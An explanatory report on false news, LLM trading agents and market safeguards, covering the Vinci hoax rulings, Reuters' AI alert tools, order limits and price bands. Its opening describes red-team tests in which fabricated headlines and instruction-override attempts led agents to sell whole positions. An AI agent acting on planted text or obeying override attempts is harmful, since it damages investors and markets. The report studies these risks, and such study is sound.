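Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested a trading agent on about 10,000 decisions involving 15 American shares. Fabricated news changed the agent's decision 62% of the time, while attempts to override its instructions succeeded 14% of the time. The researchers repeated 150 decisions without false news and none changed, so random variation can't explain the result. A typical false item led the agent to commit about $16,000 of the $20,000 it could spend.

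Their main agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and had no tools to look anything up. Larger models ignored some kinds of misleading text but still acted on most invented factual claims, and GPT-5 did no better. Whether the agent acted on an unsupported claim could depend on how the claim was presented. In their review of trading-agent designs, Wang and Saxena tested three newer models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google. All three sold their whole position after reading one false headline, and did the same after reading the forged Emulex release of 2000.

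An agent can be right to change its decision after reading a false headline. If most reports of a chief executive's arrest are true, selling immediately may be the best policy for an agent that can't check them, as it is for the fund in the invented example. Selling everything is harder to defend, because an unsure agent can sell part of its holding. An agent that ignored every headline would get a perfect score on these tests but would miss every real bankruptcy. Pairing each false headline with a similar true one and measuring the difference in response would test judgement better.

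### What the tests leave out

TradeTrap replayed recorded prices, which could not react to the invented stories, as if the agent were the only trader who had read them. When a false headline spreads in a live market, the price falls within minutes and then recovers, so an agent that sells a little late sells near the bottom. Replays leave out this loss and can therefore understate the harm. They also leave out the profit that a very fast agent might make by selling before everyone else.

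Other features of the test exaggerate the harm. More than two-thirds of the items that the Bitcoin agent retrieved were false, far more than in any professional feed, and nobody had to approve the agents' orders. TradeTrap also charged no trading fees, which inflates the returns of an agent that trades often, and one month is far too short to judge returns. The adaptive agent's return for the month with genuine news annualizes to 280%, which no investor should expect.

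Wang and Saxena's review includes a simulated market in which the agents' orders move the price. With 400 agents, one false headline caused a crash in every run. Each agent sold its whole position in a single order, all within the same decision cycle. Large funds generally split their orders and don't all hold the same shares, so a real market would probably fall less. The simulation supports the concern, raised by earlier experiments with misleading commentary, that agents make the same errors, but it doesn't show how many real agents it would take to cause a crash.

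The academic designs are also some way from being working products. Of the 15 that Wang and Saxena reviewed, seven have public code, and none of that code can place an order.

### How far real money follows a model's decisions

The best public evidence of live use concerns private investors. According to Wang and Saxena's review, Robinhood, an American broker, lets customers connect outside AI agents to their accounts, and more than 150,000 accounts were connected by September 2026. Interactive Brokers and Public.com offer similar connections. The count doesn't show how much money the accounts hold, how often the agents trade, or how many customers approve each order themselves.

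Some users do keep that control. *AllPath* (2026) describes an agent that one person uses to manage real positions. Every proposal goes into a queue before the agent acts on it, and each trading rule has one of four settings: the agent notifies its owner, waits for approval, trades by itself within limits, or follows a mechanical rule that leaves the model no discretion. With either of the first two settings, a person can question a false headline, but this adds the delay that makes checking expensive for a fund.

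There is much less evidence about funds. Hedge funds have subscribed to RavenPack since it began, according to von Beschwitz and colleagues, so some clearly use machine-made scores. A subscription alone does not show whether a score triggers an order or is one input among hundreds. Wang and Saxena cite a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72% of American banks lacked a way to shut down an AI model or a procedure for reporting its failures. The survey covered AI in banks generally, and most of those models probably have nothing to do with trading.

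Private investors' agents could still matter for small companies. If a tenth of the Robinhood accounts each held $1,000 of shares in the same company, together they would own $15 million, more than a third of the value of the average company in Clarke and colleagues' sample of paid articles. If their agents read the same false headline and sold, there might be few buyers, whereas the same orders in Apple's shares would make no visible difference.

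## Verification in newsrooms and the legal duty to check

Few trading programs check whether a story is true, and a fund that stops to check can lose most of its profit on genuine news. A news agency can check a story once for all its clients, but agencies also compete on speed. *How Reuters is using artificial intelligence* (Roush, 2026) quotes a Nieman Lab article by Erik Bucy and Milad Jalalian Ebrahimi, who warn that traders could lose a lot of money if Reuters reported a central bank's decision even 30 seconds late. The Vinci hoax of 2016 led French courts to decide how far the need for speed excuses an agency that publishes without checking.

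### How journalists check a release

| Step | How a journalist does it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the sender and web address | Compare the address with one the company has used before | A forged address may differ only in its ending |
| Look on the company's own site | Type the known address and look for the same release | A link in the release may lead to a copy of the site |
| Call the company | Ring a number already on file | The number on the release may be the forger's |
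| Read the date | Find out when the document first appeared, and compare its figures with current ones | An old web page may carry no date |
| Trace the claim to its original | Find the document, recording or person it came from | Several outlets may all be repeating one source |
| Withdraw and correct | Delete the alert and send a new one that states the error | Other outlets and programs may already have used the first version |

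Checking the date would have shown that the United Airlines story circulating in 2008 was old. A search for the original interview would have exposed the false tariff headline of April 2025, because a clip was already online. A false statement can also come from a genuine source, as the energy secretary's tanker post did in March 2026. Verifying the sender would not have caught that error, and only a call to the navy or the secretary's own department might have.

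### The Vinci hoax

At 16:05 on 22 November 2016, during trading hours in Paris, Bloomberg's speed desk received a 590-word release in French. According to the release, an internal audit at Vinci had found that the company had wrongly moved about €3.6 billion of operating costs to its balance sheet over 18 months, so its reported profits were really losses. Also according to the release, Vinci had dismissed its finance director and informed the AMF, France's market regulator, and would hold a press conference the next day.

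The forger had prepared carefully. The e-mail came from an address ending in vinci.group, whereas Vinci uses vinci.com. The release named Vinci's real spokesman but gave the number of a phone line opened under a stolen identity. A link led to a copy of Vinci's website, where the release appeared in French and English. The Paris appeal court's ruling, *Arrêt du 16 septembre 2021* (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021), sets out these details from the police investigation, which Bloomberg cited in its appeal. The forger had also paid for the web address in Bitcoin and sent the e-mail over a café's Wi-Fi.

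The times in the table come from that ruling and from the AMF's *Décision n° 18 du 11 décembre 2019* (2019), the regulator's decision to fine Bloomberg.

| Paris time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:05 | The release arrives |
| 16:06:04–16:07 | Two journalists publish ten alerts, two of them repeats |
| 16:08 | A colleague who used to cover Vinci warns them that a forger had imitated the company in 2014 |
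| 16:10 | Bloomberg reaches the real spokesman, who denies everything |
| 16:14:07–16:16:32 | Bloomberg deletes the alerts and publishes five corrections |
| About 16:14 | Vinci's shares are down 18.28% |
| 16:27 | A second forged release arrives |
| 17:02 | Vinci publishes a denial on its website |
| Close | The shares end the day down 3.78% |

Bloomberg's staff twice called the number on the release, and someone told them that Vinci had sent it. They doubted this person's identity, so they also contacted Vinci's real spokesman, whom the head of the Paris bureau knew personally. The conflicting answers may explain part of the four-minute gap between his denial and the first correction. Vinci's share price was probably still falling during those minutes.

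The second, subtler forgery came from an address ending in vinci-group.com and posed as Vinci's denial of the hoax. It denied that Vinci had dismissed its finance director but did not mention the accounts, and it claimed that the hoaxers had used information leaked from Vinci's offices. A trader could have concluded that the accounting problems were real. Bloomberg published several more items about Vinci between 16:27 and 16:52.

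By the close, the shares had regained about four-fifths of their fall, slightly less than Emulex and United regained on the days of their false stories. Investors who sold because of the hoax lost €6.5 million, according to the AMF. The police never identified the forger, and prosecutors closed the criminal case.

### What the checks would have caught

Before publishing the first alert, the two journalists looked at the date and place on the release and judged from its general appearance that it came from a company they knew. They told the AMF's investigators that they had read only parts of it and had not been able to see the sender's address. They published after 64 seconds, although reading the whole text at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute would have taken two and a half minutes.

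| Clue | What would have revealed it | How telling it was |
|---|---|---|
| Address ending in vinci.group | A look at the sender or at the links | Strong |
| No such release on Vinci's real site | Typing the usual address | Strong, though a genuine release can reach agencies before it appears online |
| Spokesman's denial | A call to a number on file | Decisive |
| Denial of rumours that Vinci was insolvent | Reading to the end | Fairly strong, as Vinci had reported sound finances a month earlier |
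| English-sounding legal terms, such as "procédure d'insolvabilité" | Reading to the end | Weak on its own |
| Grave news during trading hours, with a press conference only the next day | Reading to the end | Weak on its own |

The odd wording looks more suspicious in hindsight than it would have at the time. The appeal court objected to the sensational claim that Vinci's managers were "very shocked". But the forger seems to have adapted a genuine 2002 release in which the American telecoms company WorldCom disclosed its accounting irregularities in similar words. Bloomberg also gave the court genuine releases that contained mistakes or English turns of phrase, or that companies had sent during trading hours.

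The desk's failure to call sooner is much harder to excuse. The colleague raised the alarm at 16:08, and the real spokesman had denied the release by 16:10. If the desk had started calling at 16:05, it might have had the answer by 16:07.

Bloomberg also had software, NQUE, that showed e-mails from approved addresses in green and those from unknown addresses in red, and blocked addresses listed as unreliable. Bloomberg blamed the journalists for ignoring the software's warning, but the AMF did not accept this. The approved list covered only eight of the 40 companies in the CAC 40, the main French share index. Vinci was not one of them, so a genuine Vinci release would have appeared in red too. Journalists could also dismiss the warning with one click.

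A warning that appears so often carries little information. Suppose all 40 companies send equal numbers of releases and every forgery appears in red. Then 80% of genuine releases also appear in red, so the warning multiplies the odds of a forgery by only 1.25. If the approved list had covered 39 of the companies, 2.5% of genuine releases would have appeared in red, and the warning would have multiplied the odds by 40.

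### What a news agency should have known

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation had applied for less than five months when the hoax took place. Under Article 12, spreading false information that could push a share price to an artificial level counts as market manipulation if the person responsible "knew or should have known" that it was false. When the information is journalism, Article 21 requires authorities to take account of press freedom and the rules of the profession, unless the journalists profit from the information or intend to mislead the market.

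Nobody accused Bloomberg of either, so it argued that Article 21 exempted it because it had passed on the release in good faith. The AMF disagreed and fined it €5 million in December 2019. The case ended on 14 February 2024 in the Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court. Its ruling, *Freedom of the press and the protection of financial markets* (2024), distinguishes three situations.

| Journalist's conduct | Can the regulator punish the false report as manipulation? |
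|---|---|
| Followed the profession's rules, with no profit and no intention to mislead | No |
| Broke the profession's rules, with no profit and no intention to mislead | Yes, where the rules on press freedom allow it |
| Profited or intended to mislead | Yes, without the special protection for journalists |

The case against Bloomberg depended on whether its journalists should have known that the release was false. The appeal court drew on the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, under which a more serious allegation needs a firmer factual basis. An allegation of accounting fraud at a named company is very serious, and the journalists knew this, since one of them told the police that accounting scandals can bring companies down.

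The press can sometimes rely on a source, such as an official report, without further research. The court decided that a release sent by ordinary e-mail, with several odd passages, was not such a source. The journalists therefore had to check it, and simple checks would quickly have shown that it was false, so they should have known.

On this reasoning, a convincing forgery doesn't excuse an agency that made no checks. The quality of the forgery could matter a great deal if the agency made reasonable checks and was still deceived, and its journalists would then probably belong in the first row of the table.

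Bloomberg also argued that a company cannot defame itself, so a journalist who passes on a company's own bad news has no need to verify it. This assumes that the release is genuine, which is what the check should establish. The court rejected the argument for a different reason, holding that a statement is defamatory because of the facts it alleges, whoever makes it. Dow Jones and the German agency dpa also carried the story, but only after Bloomberg had published it, so their reports could not have given Bloomberg a reason to trust the release.

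In the Bloomberg case, the court accepted that the nature of financial news, including the need for speed, affects how much checking a journalist must do, but held that it doesn't remove the duty to check. It reasoned that fast publication helps investors only if the information is accurate, or at least credible enough.

The courts held Bloomberg responsible because the alerts had gone out on its terminals. The AMF also doubted that Bloomberg regarded its journalists' conduct as a flagrant breach of its procedures. Bloomberg had cut their annual bonuses by a third, to €3,000 and €2,000, but had raised one journalist's salary by 2.4%.

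In September 2021 the appeal court cut the fine to €3 million because the AMF had ignored Bloomberg's quick corrections, which had helped the share price recover. The Court of Cassation upheld that sum, 3% of the legal maximum of €100 million. Bloomberg had declined to disclose its turnover and did not argue that the fine threatened its journalism.

### The press-freedom objection

Several journalists' organisations supported Bloomberg. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, an American group, argues in *Bloomberg v. Autorité des Marchés Financiers* (2021) that the AMF turned a clause meant to protect journalists into a burden on them. It also objects to a regulator imposing its own editorial standards and warns that large fines would discourage financial reporting. Bloomberg added that agencies afraid of punishment would censor themselves, leaving investors less well informed.

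The courts answered that the standards came from journalists themselves. The Munich Charter, which European journalists' organisations adopted in 1971, requires journalists to publish only information whose origin they know, or to add the necessary reservations. The charter of France's national journalists' union puts checking sources ahead of urgency. Bloomberg's own guide, *The Bloomberg Way*, instructed staff to "start by verifying the release to make sure it's authentic".

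This answer is fairly convincing, because hardly any journalist would defend publishing news of a fraud without checking it. If an agency's own guide can be used against it, other agencies might be tempted to write vaguer ones, but they would gain little because the charters would still apply.

The risk to reporting seems greater when a reporter can't settle the facts by asking the company. In the Vinci case, the only question was whether Vinci had sent the release, and its spokesman could answer that in one phone call. When a whistleblower alleges fraud, the company may deny it whether or not it is true, and a reporter can't be sure how much evidence a regulator would consider enough.

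The Court of Cassation also ruled that information about listed companies' finances, written for investors, matters less in a democracy than reporting on subjects of general interest, so the law may restrict it further. This broader argument should worry financial journalists more than the fine. The two kinds of news overlap. Vinci employed more than 185,000 people in about 100 countries, according to its denial of the hoax (Vinci, 2016), and a real fraud there would have mattered to many people who owned none of its shares.

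The French courts saw no need to ask the Court of Justice of the European Union how to read Article 21. Their interpretation is therefore settled in France, but courts in other EU countries could still read the article differently.

### Reuters' Fact Genie

Reuters has automated part of the work that Bloomberg's two journalists did by hand. Its tool, Fact Genie, reads a press release and suggests alerts. Reuters' *AI and the Future of News* describes an early version that used OpenAI's GPT-4o and highlighted the passages behind each suggestion so that a journalist could compare the two. ZenML's *Global News Organization's AI-Powered Content Production and Verification System* summarizes a podcast interview with Jane Barrett, Reuters' head of AI strategy. According to that summary, the highlighting appears when the journalist clicks to approve an alert.

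In an interview with a colleague published in *From lab to newsroom* (Gupta, 2025), Reuters' speed editor, Chris Peters, said that the tool scans a document in under five seconds and that the first alert often goes out within six. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi give six to eight seconds for some financial alerts. It is unclear whether these times are measured from the release's arrival, which may leave the journalist as little as a second or two after the scan, or from when the suggestion appears, which would leave the full six to eight seconds. These are probably the fast cases, because a product manager in the same interview says that a later model, GPT-4o mini, takes ten seconds to generate alerts. Reuters' target for the key alerts is 30 seconds.

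In six to eight seconds a person can read about 24 to 32 words. That is enough for a one-line alert and perhaps a short highlighted passage, so a careful journalist could catch a wrong figure, a reversed sign or the wrong company. The journalist would not have time to open the company's website, finish a phone call or read the rest of the release, where a later sentence might change the meaning.

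The highlighting helps journalists check that an alert matches the release, but in the Vinci case the release itself was forged. If Fact Genie had processed it, the tool would have suggested alerts about the audit and the finance director that matched the highlighted passages, and a journalist comparing the two would have found nothing wrong.

Peters says that 250 to 300 journalists publish about 100,000 business alerts a month, or roughly 17 per journalist per working day. That average would leave plenty of time to check each one, but releases arrive in bunches, and an agency's clients want each alert before its rivals' clients get it.

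In another Thomson Reuters experiment, a tool that wrote synopses for legal editors made junior editors faster, but senior editors took longer because they analysed the tool's choices and reread the original. Such tools may therefore save time partly because editors check less. Schulz (2025), in *AI solution development and evaluation for human in the loop writing tools*, reports comments from Reuters editors who had more time to work on suggested bullet points for stories. One editor deleted a bullet that repeated the headline, and another had to adjust and shorten all three suggestions.

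### Summaries with and without review

Reuters now also uses Fact Genie to write "urgents", stories of up to three paragraphs that follow the first alerts. Roush reported in March 2026 that Reuters' editor-in-chief, Alessandra Galloni, says nothing goes out until a person has checked that it is correct. LSEG's promise that journalists and editors oversee every Reuters Super Summary of a company's earnings is vaguer, since oversight could mean anything from comparing each number with the filing to glancing at the text.

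The promise is at least feasible. LSEG's *Spotting the hidden alpha* gives an initial target of 4,000 American and Canadian companies. If they all report within the same 30 working days each quarter, Reuters would have to publish about 130 summaries a day. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 11 hours a day, which two people could share.

LSEG's other AI product, News Briefs, goes out without human review. *Public Technologies News Briefs* (2025) puts the volume at nearly 2,500 items per business day, while another LSEG product sheet puts it at 1,700. At five minutes each, reviewing 2,500 briefs would take about 208 hours a day, the work of 26 full-time staff. The briefs now cover more than 21,000 listed companies, so the largest group of companies gets the least checking. Many of these companies are presumably small, and few other outlets would report on them and reveal an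 error.

### Error rates and house rules

Neither Reuters nor LSEG gives an error rate in its public descriptions of these products. In the interview that Gupta published, a Thomson Reuters research manager said his team monitors the models' accuracy continuously, because a model can give different answers to the same request, but gave no figure. In *The tools that keep Reuters journalists*, Ramachandran, Reuters' chief technology officer, acknowledges that Fact Genie has got some news judgements wrong but doesn't say how many.

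The only public accuracy figure dates from mid-2023. Barrett told Brunswick Review (2025) that the first prompt Reuters tried then "scored 95%" at extracting the key facts from a press release. She did not explain the scoring, and Reuters has since changed both its models and its prompts. A current figure would be useful because Reuters drafts so many alerts. If 5% of 100,000 draft alerts a month were wrong and journalists caught nine in ten of them, about 500 wrong alerts would go out every month. The true number could be far lower, and Reuters could show this by publishing its monitoring results.

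Bloomberg claims that 99% of its AI summaries met its standards, but that figure covers summaries of its own articles, not alerts.

The Associated Press (AP) has relaxed its rules on AI. In 2023 it told staff not to use ChatGPT to create publishable content and to treat anything a generative tool produced as "unvetted source material". It later allowed a few experiments, such as Spanish translations, but required a journalist to edit the results (America's Newspapers' *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards*). According to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026), AP journalists may now use AI to write headlines and story summaries, but not to replace checking facts and sources, and a journalist must review everything the AI produces.

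Reuters' rules make journalists responsible for AI errors in their work. "You can't say, 'Oh, the AI got it wrong'", Barrett told Brunswick Review. A committee that includes the editor-in-chief and the general counsel meets monthly to review new tools. Barrett said that if Reuters ever sent AI text straight to clients, it would label the text and have people regularly test the models for accuracy and bias.

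These rules settle who is responsible but are less specific about what a review involves. Taken literally, the AP's old phrase "unvetted source material" would require a journalist to check an AI-written headline as carefully as a tip from a stranger. *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* (2026), a research review by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), finds that newsroom policies tend to emphasise principles and values and often lack practical guidance. A practical rule for alerts might set a minimum review time or list the subjects that always require a phone call.

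### Alerts drafted by a program

No court in the Vinci case had to consider an alert drafted by a program. The middle column of the table shows what the French rulings settled, and the last column is inference.

| Question | Settled in France | Inference for a program's alert |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | The company that publishes | The same company, since responsibility followed publication and not authorship |
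| Does speed excuse a missing check? | No, though it can reduce how much checking the law requires | Six seconds may be enough for a routine dividend but not for a fraud |
| Can the company blame its staff or software? | Bloomberg could not | An argument that the program made the mistake would probably fail too |
| Do the rules protecting journalism apply? | Yes, for alerts that journalists publish to inform the public | Probably yes if a journalist approves the alert; unclear if nobody does |

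Peters said in the same interview that Reuters can automate structured data such as earnings, while events such as the dismissal of a chief executive need extremely fast human reporting. Under the French rulings, however, a surprising dismissal is the kind of news that needs the firmest evidence. An agency could meet both demands by letting a journalist approve routine alerts in seconds and having the program hold any alert about fraud, insolvency or a sudden dismissal until someone has confirmed the source.

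Software could do much of that confirmation. A program can compare a sender's address with an approved list and look for the release on the company's real website far faster than a person can. If such checks become common, a regulator might argue that an agency without them should have known about a forgery the checks would have caught. The AMF's criticism of NQUE suggests that the regulator would examine both whether an agency had the software and how well it worked.

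The Vinci rulings concerned a forged document. If a program misread a genuine release, a court would instead have to decide whether the journalist who approved the alert should have noticed the mistake. Fact Genie's highlighting could count against Reuters, because if the correct figure was on the screen beside the wrong one, it would be hard to argue that the journalist could not have known.

The law is least clear on text that nobody reviews, such as LSEG's News Briefs. LSEG might argue that the briefs are journalism, but the profession's rules would then require checks that nobody makes. If they are not journalism, the special protection in Article 21 does not apply, and the question is whether the company should have known that a brief was false. The label "without human review" might count as a reservation that the Munich Charter allows, or as an admission that nobody checked the text.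 Responsibility might fall on LSEG, on its partner Public Technologies, which produces the briefs, or on both. In the Vinci case, the alerts' appearance on Bloomberg's own terminals was enough to make Bloomberg responsible.

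## Safeguards at funds, exchanges and regulators

A careful news agency can still pass on a false statement, especially when the mistake comes from a genuine official. Funds, brokers and exchanges can then only limit the damage. Regulators have documented in detail how trading firms limit the size and price of their orders, but have written much less about whether the firms check the news behind those orders.

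Most of the detail on safeguards comes from two documents. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. A February briefing from the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA (2026), covers how national authorities should supervise automated trading. Neither describes a firm checking whether a news item is true.

| Safeguard | Known use | What regulators ask for |
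|---|---|---|
| Approved source list | Bloomberg's Paris newsroom had one in 2016, but Vinci was not on it | Not in the FCA or ESMA documents |
| Second independent source | A newsroom rule; missing from 15 academic designs for trading agents | Not in the FCA or ESMA documents |
| Date and novelty filter | LSEG's analytics count similar items, by default over seven days at most | ESMA mentions warnings about old data feeds, which concern late data more than old stories |
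| Limits on orders | All ten firms in the FCA review | Required in the EU and the UK |
| Human sign-off | One private investor's trading agent queues its proposals for approval | American guidance suggests that firms consider it |
| Shutdown | Most American banks in one survey lacked this or a procedure for reporting AI failures | Required for automated trading in the EU and the UK |

### Checks on the news itself

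Funds can guard against false news by waiting before they trade, but in three of these four cases they would have had to wait more than 20 minutes. Bloomberg began correcting its Vinci alerts after eight minutes. The denial of United's bankruptcy took 23 minutes to reach Bloomberg's clients, the White House took 22 minutes to deny the tariff headline, and the tanker post stayed up for about 25 minutes.

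A half-hour wait before trading would have outlasted all four episodes, but Christensen and colleagues found that a delay of five seconds cost a trader more than two-fifths of the gain on genuine company results. A fund could wait only on dramatic claims, such as a bankruptcy or an arrest. However, when those claims are true, they are also the ones on which trading quickly earns the most.

Checking for a second source is often quicker, but that source must be independent. On 7 April 2025, a program that only counted outlets would have found the tariff headline on CNBC and Reuters within ten minutes of the first known post. A better check would have looked for independent evidence, such as a recording of the interview or a White House statement.

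### Limits on orders

The EU and the UK both apply RTS 6, a set of technical rules for firms that trade by algorithm. It requires a firm to check every order before sending it, using five kinds of control: a price collar, which rejects orders too far from a reference price; a maximum order value; a maximum number of shares per order; a limit on messages to the exchange; and a limit on how many times a program can repeat the same trade.

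ESMA divides these controls into hard and soft blocks. A hard block stops the order, and a trader can't override it, even with someone else's consent, until the firm has reviewed the limit. A soft block warns the trader at a lower threshold. ESMA recommends that overriding a soft block should take some effort, such as typing the order again. Bloomberg's warning about unknown senders, which took one click to dismiss, showed that a warning can fail when it is too easy to override.

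A trading program can easily get around a limit on single orders by accident. Suppose the limit is 10,000 shares and a false headline leads the program to sell 100,000. If it splits the sale into ten equal orders, each one passes. ESMA therefore expects firms to limit the total as well as each order.

Firms choose the settings for their price collars, and those settings determine whether the collars protect against false news. In 2008, a 5% collar around the last trade would have let a program sell United's shares down to $3, because the collar would have fallen with each trade. A 5% collar around $11.85, the price before the false bankruptcy story, would have stopped the program at $11.26, but it would also have stopped a fund from getting out if United really had been bankrupt.

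ESMA's briefing comes closest to addressing false news where it advises firms setting these limits to consider all the signals their systems might act on, including those from generative AI. A cautious firm would therefore set its limits so that it could bear the loss if the news score for a large holding went to its worst possible value in one second. The briefing isn't binding and sets no figure for an acceptable loss.

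These rules apply even if a person approves each order, because ESMA counts an order as algorithmic if a program decided its timing, price or size. Using a program only to point out an opportunity is not algorithmic trading if a person then places the order without an algorithm, as when a trader reads a language model's summary and types in a sale. ESMA still expects the trader's firm to have controls against mistaken orders, but gives it much more freedom in choosing them.

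A firm that uses another company's algorithm remains fully responsible for it. ESMA suggests that firms consider new tests whenever they replace a data feed or retrain a model. A broker that gives a fund direct access to an exchange must apply its own limits to the fund's orders, regardless of any limits the fund has. In the United States, the SEC's Market Access Rule likewise requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit limits or look mistaken in price or size.

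The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that all ten firms had adequate controls of this kind. This is reasonably good evidence that such controls are adequate at firms that trade with their own money in Britain. The quality of the firms' testing varied more. Some replayed past periods of market stress and quickly added new ones, while others tested only a narrow range of scenarios. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the vendor's simulations. The FCA asked two firms for attestations, which are formal commitments to fix problems.

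Firms must also have a kill switch, which the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys describes as a way to withdraw unexecuted orders immediately. The switch can't undo completed trades. It is also better suited to a faulty program than to a false story, because a program that sells on a false headline is working as intended, and its operators have no reason to stop it until they doubt the headline.

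### Automatic pauses

American exchanges use a system called Limit Up-Limit Down, which sets automatic price bands for individual shares. Each band extends a percentage above and below the share's average price over the previous five minutes.

| Share | Previous closing price | Band |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, Russell 1000 and some exchange-traded products | Above $3 | 5% |
| Other shares | Above $3 | 10% |
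| Any share | $0.75 to $3 | 20% |
| Any share | Below $0.75 | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less |

In the last 25 minutes of the day, the bands double for shares in the first row and for those that closed at $3 or less. When a share's lowest asking price falls to the lower band, a 15-second countdown starts. If the orders at that price don't clear in time, the exchange pauses trading for five minutes, and it may add five more. The same happens when the highest bid rises to the upper band. The LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report* found no need to recalibrate the bands, in a year that included April's market swings.

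The system didn't exist in 2008. If it had, United's shares would have reached the lower band at $11.26 or $10.67, depending on the category, instead of falling to $3 without a pause. The pause would probably have started before 10:59 and ended by about 11:09. Trading could therefore have resumed, perhaps at a much lower price, before United's denial appeared on Bloomberg at 11:16. But ten minutes would have been enough for many people to open the link and see that the article gave the share price as 97 cents.

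The same bands would have helped in the Vinci case, in which the shares fell by 18.28%. If the shares had fallen steadily from Bloomberg's first alert, they would have reached an American-style 5% band at about 16:09, when they were down by about 7%. Trading would have resumed at about 16:14:30, seconds after Bloomberg's first correction.

The bands would have done little to limit the market's reaction to the tariff headline, because a market can move a long way without any one share moving suddenly enough to hit its band. A share that rises steadily by 6% over seven minutes is never much more than 2% above its five-minute average. More volatile shares could have hit their bands, but the typical share would not have.

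American exchanges also halt the whole market when the S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close. The first two levels stop trading for 15 minutes, and the third stops it for the day. After 3:25 p.m. only the 20% level applies, according to CertFuel, an exam-preparation company. Rises never trigger these halts, so the false headline of 7 April 2025, which raised prices by nearly 6%, could not have caused one. The index was at one point that morning 4.7% below Friday's close, and a false headline that cut prices by another 2.4% at that moment would have halted the market.

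MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, requires each exchange to be able to halt trading in a share after a sharp price move. Each exchange sets its own thresholds, which vary from share to share and must take account of how easily the share trades.

### Halts for news, and pauses that delay a correction

An exchange can also halt trading in a company's stock while the company prepares a statement, as Nasdaq did for Emulex in 2000 and United in 2008. Unlike an automatic pause, this halt can last as long as the uncertainty does, but someone has to order it. Nasdaq halted United at 11:07, seven minutes after the stock hit its lowest price.

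By then the shares had recovered to about $8, so the halt interrupted the recovery. This probably did little harm, because the price was about $11.25 when trading resumed at 12:30, and anyone who would have sold at $8 during the halt was better off waiting.

An automatic trading pause can delay a share's recovery from a false story. Suppose a share worth $100 falls on such a story until its five-minute average is $90, and the company then denies the story. The upper price band is now $94.50. Buyers who want to pay $100 can't, so the share may go through a second pause on the way up. That takes five or ten minutes, which matters to someone who urgently needs to sell but very little to most other investors.

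### Overnight trading

Several American exchanges were due to start overnight trading on Sunday 6 December 2026, from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. New York time. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) cites an analysis by J.P. Morgan Asset Management that put overnight trading at 0.8% of all trading in the second quarter, when it took place through brokers and banks. With so few buyers and sellers, a false story could move a price further at night than during the day.

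The overnight rules in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) are much looser. The lower price band is 20% below the lower of two prices, the official close and the last ordinary trade as of 7:45 p.m., and the upper band is 20% above the higher of the two. The bands stay fixed all night, and trading does not pause automatically when a price reaches one.

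The bands also have a minimum width of $3 for any share that closed at $1 or more, which makes them very wide for cheap shares. This table assumes the two starting prices are the same.

| Closing price | Lowest price allowed overnight | Largest possible fall |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $40 | 20% |
| $10 | $7 | 30% |
| $4 | $1 | 75% |

With a minimum band of $3, a $4 share could lose three-quarters of its value on a false story without reaching its band. Many of the small companies that attract false articles have share prices in this range. The exchanges want the minimum so that the bands don't confine cheap shares to a range of a few cents. That concern is fair, but $3 seems a lot for a $4 share.

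If the bands block too many orders, the exchange that lists the share may halt it, and the share then can't reopen until the overnight session ends. A company that denied a false story at 10:30 p.m. might have to wait until 4 a.m. for its share price to recover, though the halt would also prevent anyone from selling at the wrong price in the meantime.

In the LULD Plan's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026), the exchanges accept that the bands could hinder price adjustments to real news, but argue that protection against freak trades in a thin market matters more. They also say that the bands would materially affect only a minority of shares. They chose to end the bands at 4 a.m. because companies often publish results before the market opens. The arrangement is temporary, and the exchanges plan to use data from the first months to design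 a replacement with bands that move during the night.

### Cancelling trades made on false news

Exchanges don't normally seem to cancel trades made on false news. After United's shares crashed, Nasdaq reviewed every trade between 10:55 and 11:08 and "determined that all trades will stand", with no appeal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *United's shares plunge 76% on bogus bankruptcy report* (2008). ABC7 New York reported only one reversal, of a trade at one cent on another exchange.

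That decision dates from 2008, but current rules support the same outcome. American exchanges can cancel a trade as "clearly erroneous" based on its price. Under the Texas Stock Exchange's rules (TXSE, 2026), a trade under review is erroneous if its price differs from a reference price by more than a set amount. A trade at the going price passes this test even if both buyer and seller were misled. Nasdaq will also use its version of the rule overnight, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026). In the EU, exchanges must be able to cancel trades in exceptional cases, which leaves them more discretion.

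Letting trades stand after a false story gives people a reason to buy while the price is down, though it seems harsh on someone who sold United at $3 and saw it back above $11 ninety minutes later. If exchanges cancelled trades whenever a story proved false, someone who bought at $3 would gain nothing when the story was false and lose about $2 a share when it was true, assuming a bankrupt United was worth 97 cents. Hardly anyone would buy on those terms, and the price would stay down for longer. More than half of United's rebound came before any public denial, so people who bought before the denial did much to correct the price.

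Cancelling trades also causes trouble for people who have already traded again. If someone bought shares at $3 and sold them at $8, and the exchange then cancelled only the purchase, they would owe shares they didn't have.

### Guidance on generative AI

FINRA, which oversees American brokers, covered AI agents for the first time in its latest guidance, published on 9 December 2025 (Debevoise, *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report*, 2025). According to FINRA's *GenAI*, the regulator's members most often use generative AI to summarise documents and extract information from them. A model can change a figure or a date when it does this.

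FINRA suggests that firms test models for accuracy, keep logs of prompts and answers, record which version of a model they used, and have people regularly check the output for errors. It also lists risks of AI agents, such as acting without human approval or beyond the user's intentions, and asks firms to think about where a person should step in.

Almost all of this is advice about what firms "may want to consider". FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* states that its observations on agents create no new requirements. FINRA's existing rules still apply, including the duty to have a reasonable system of supervision, but firms decide how many summaries to check and what error rate to accept.

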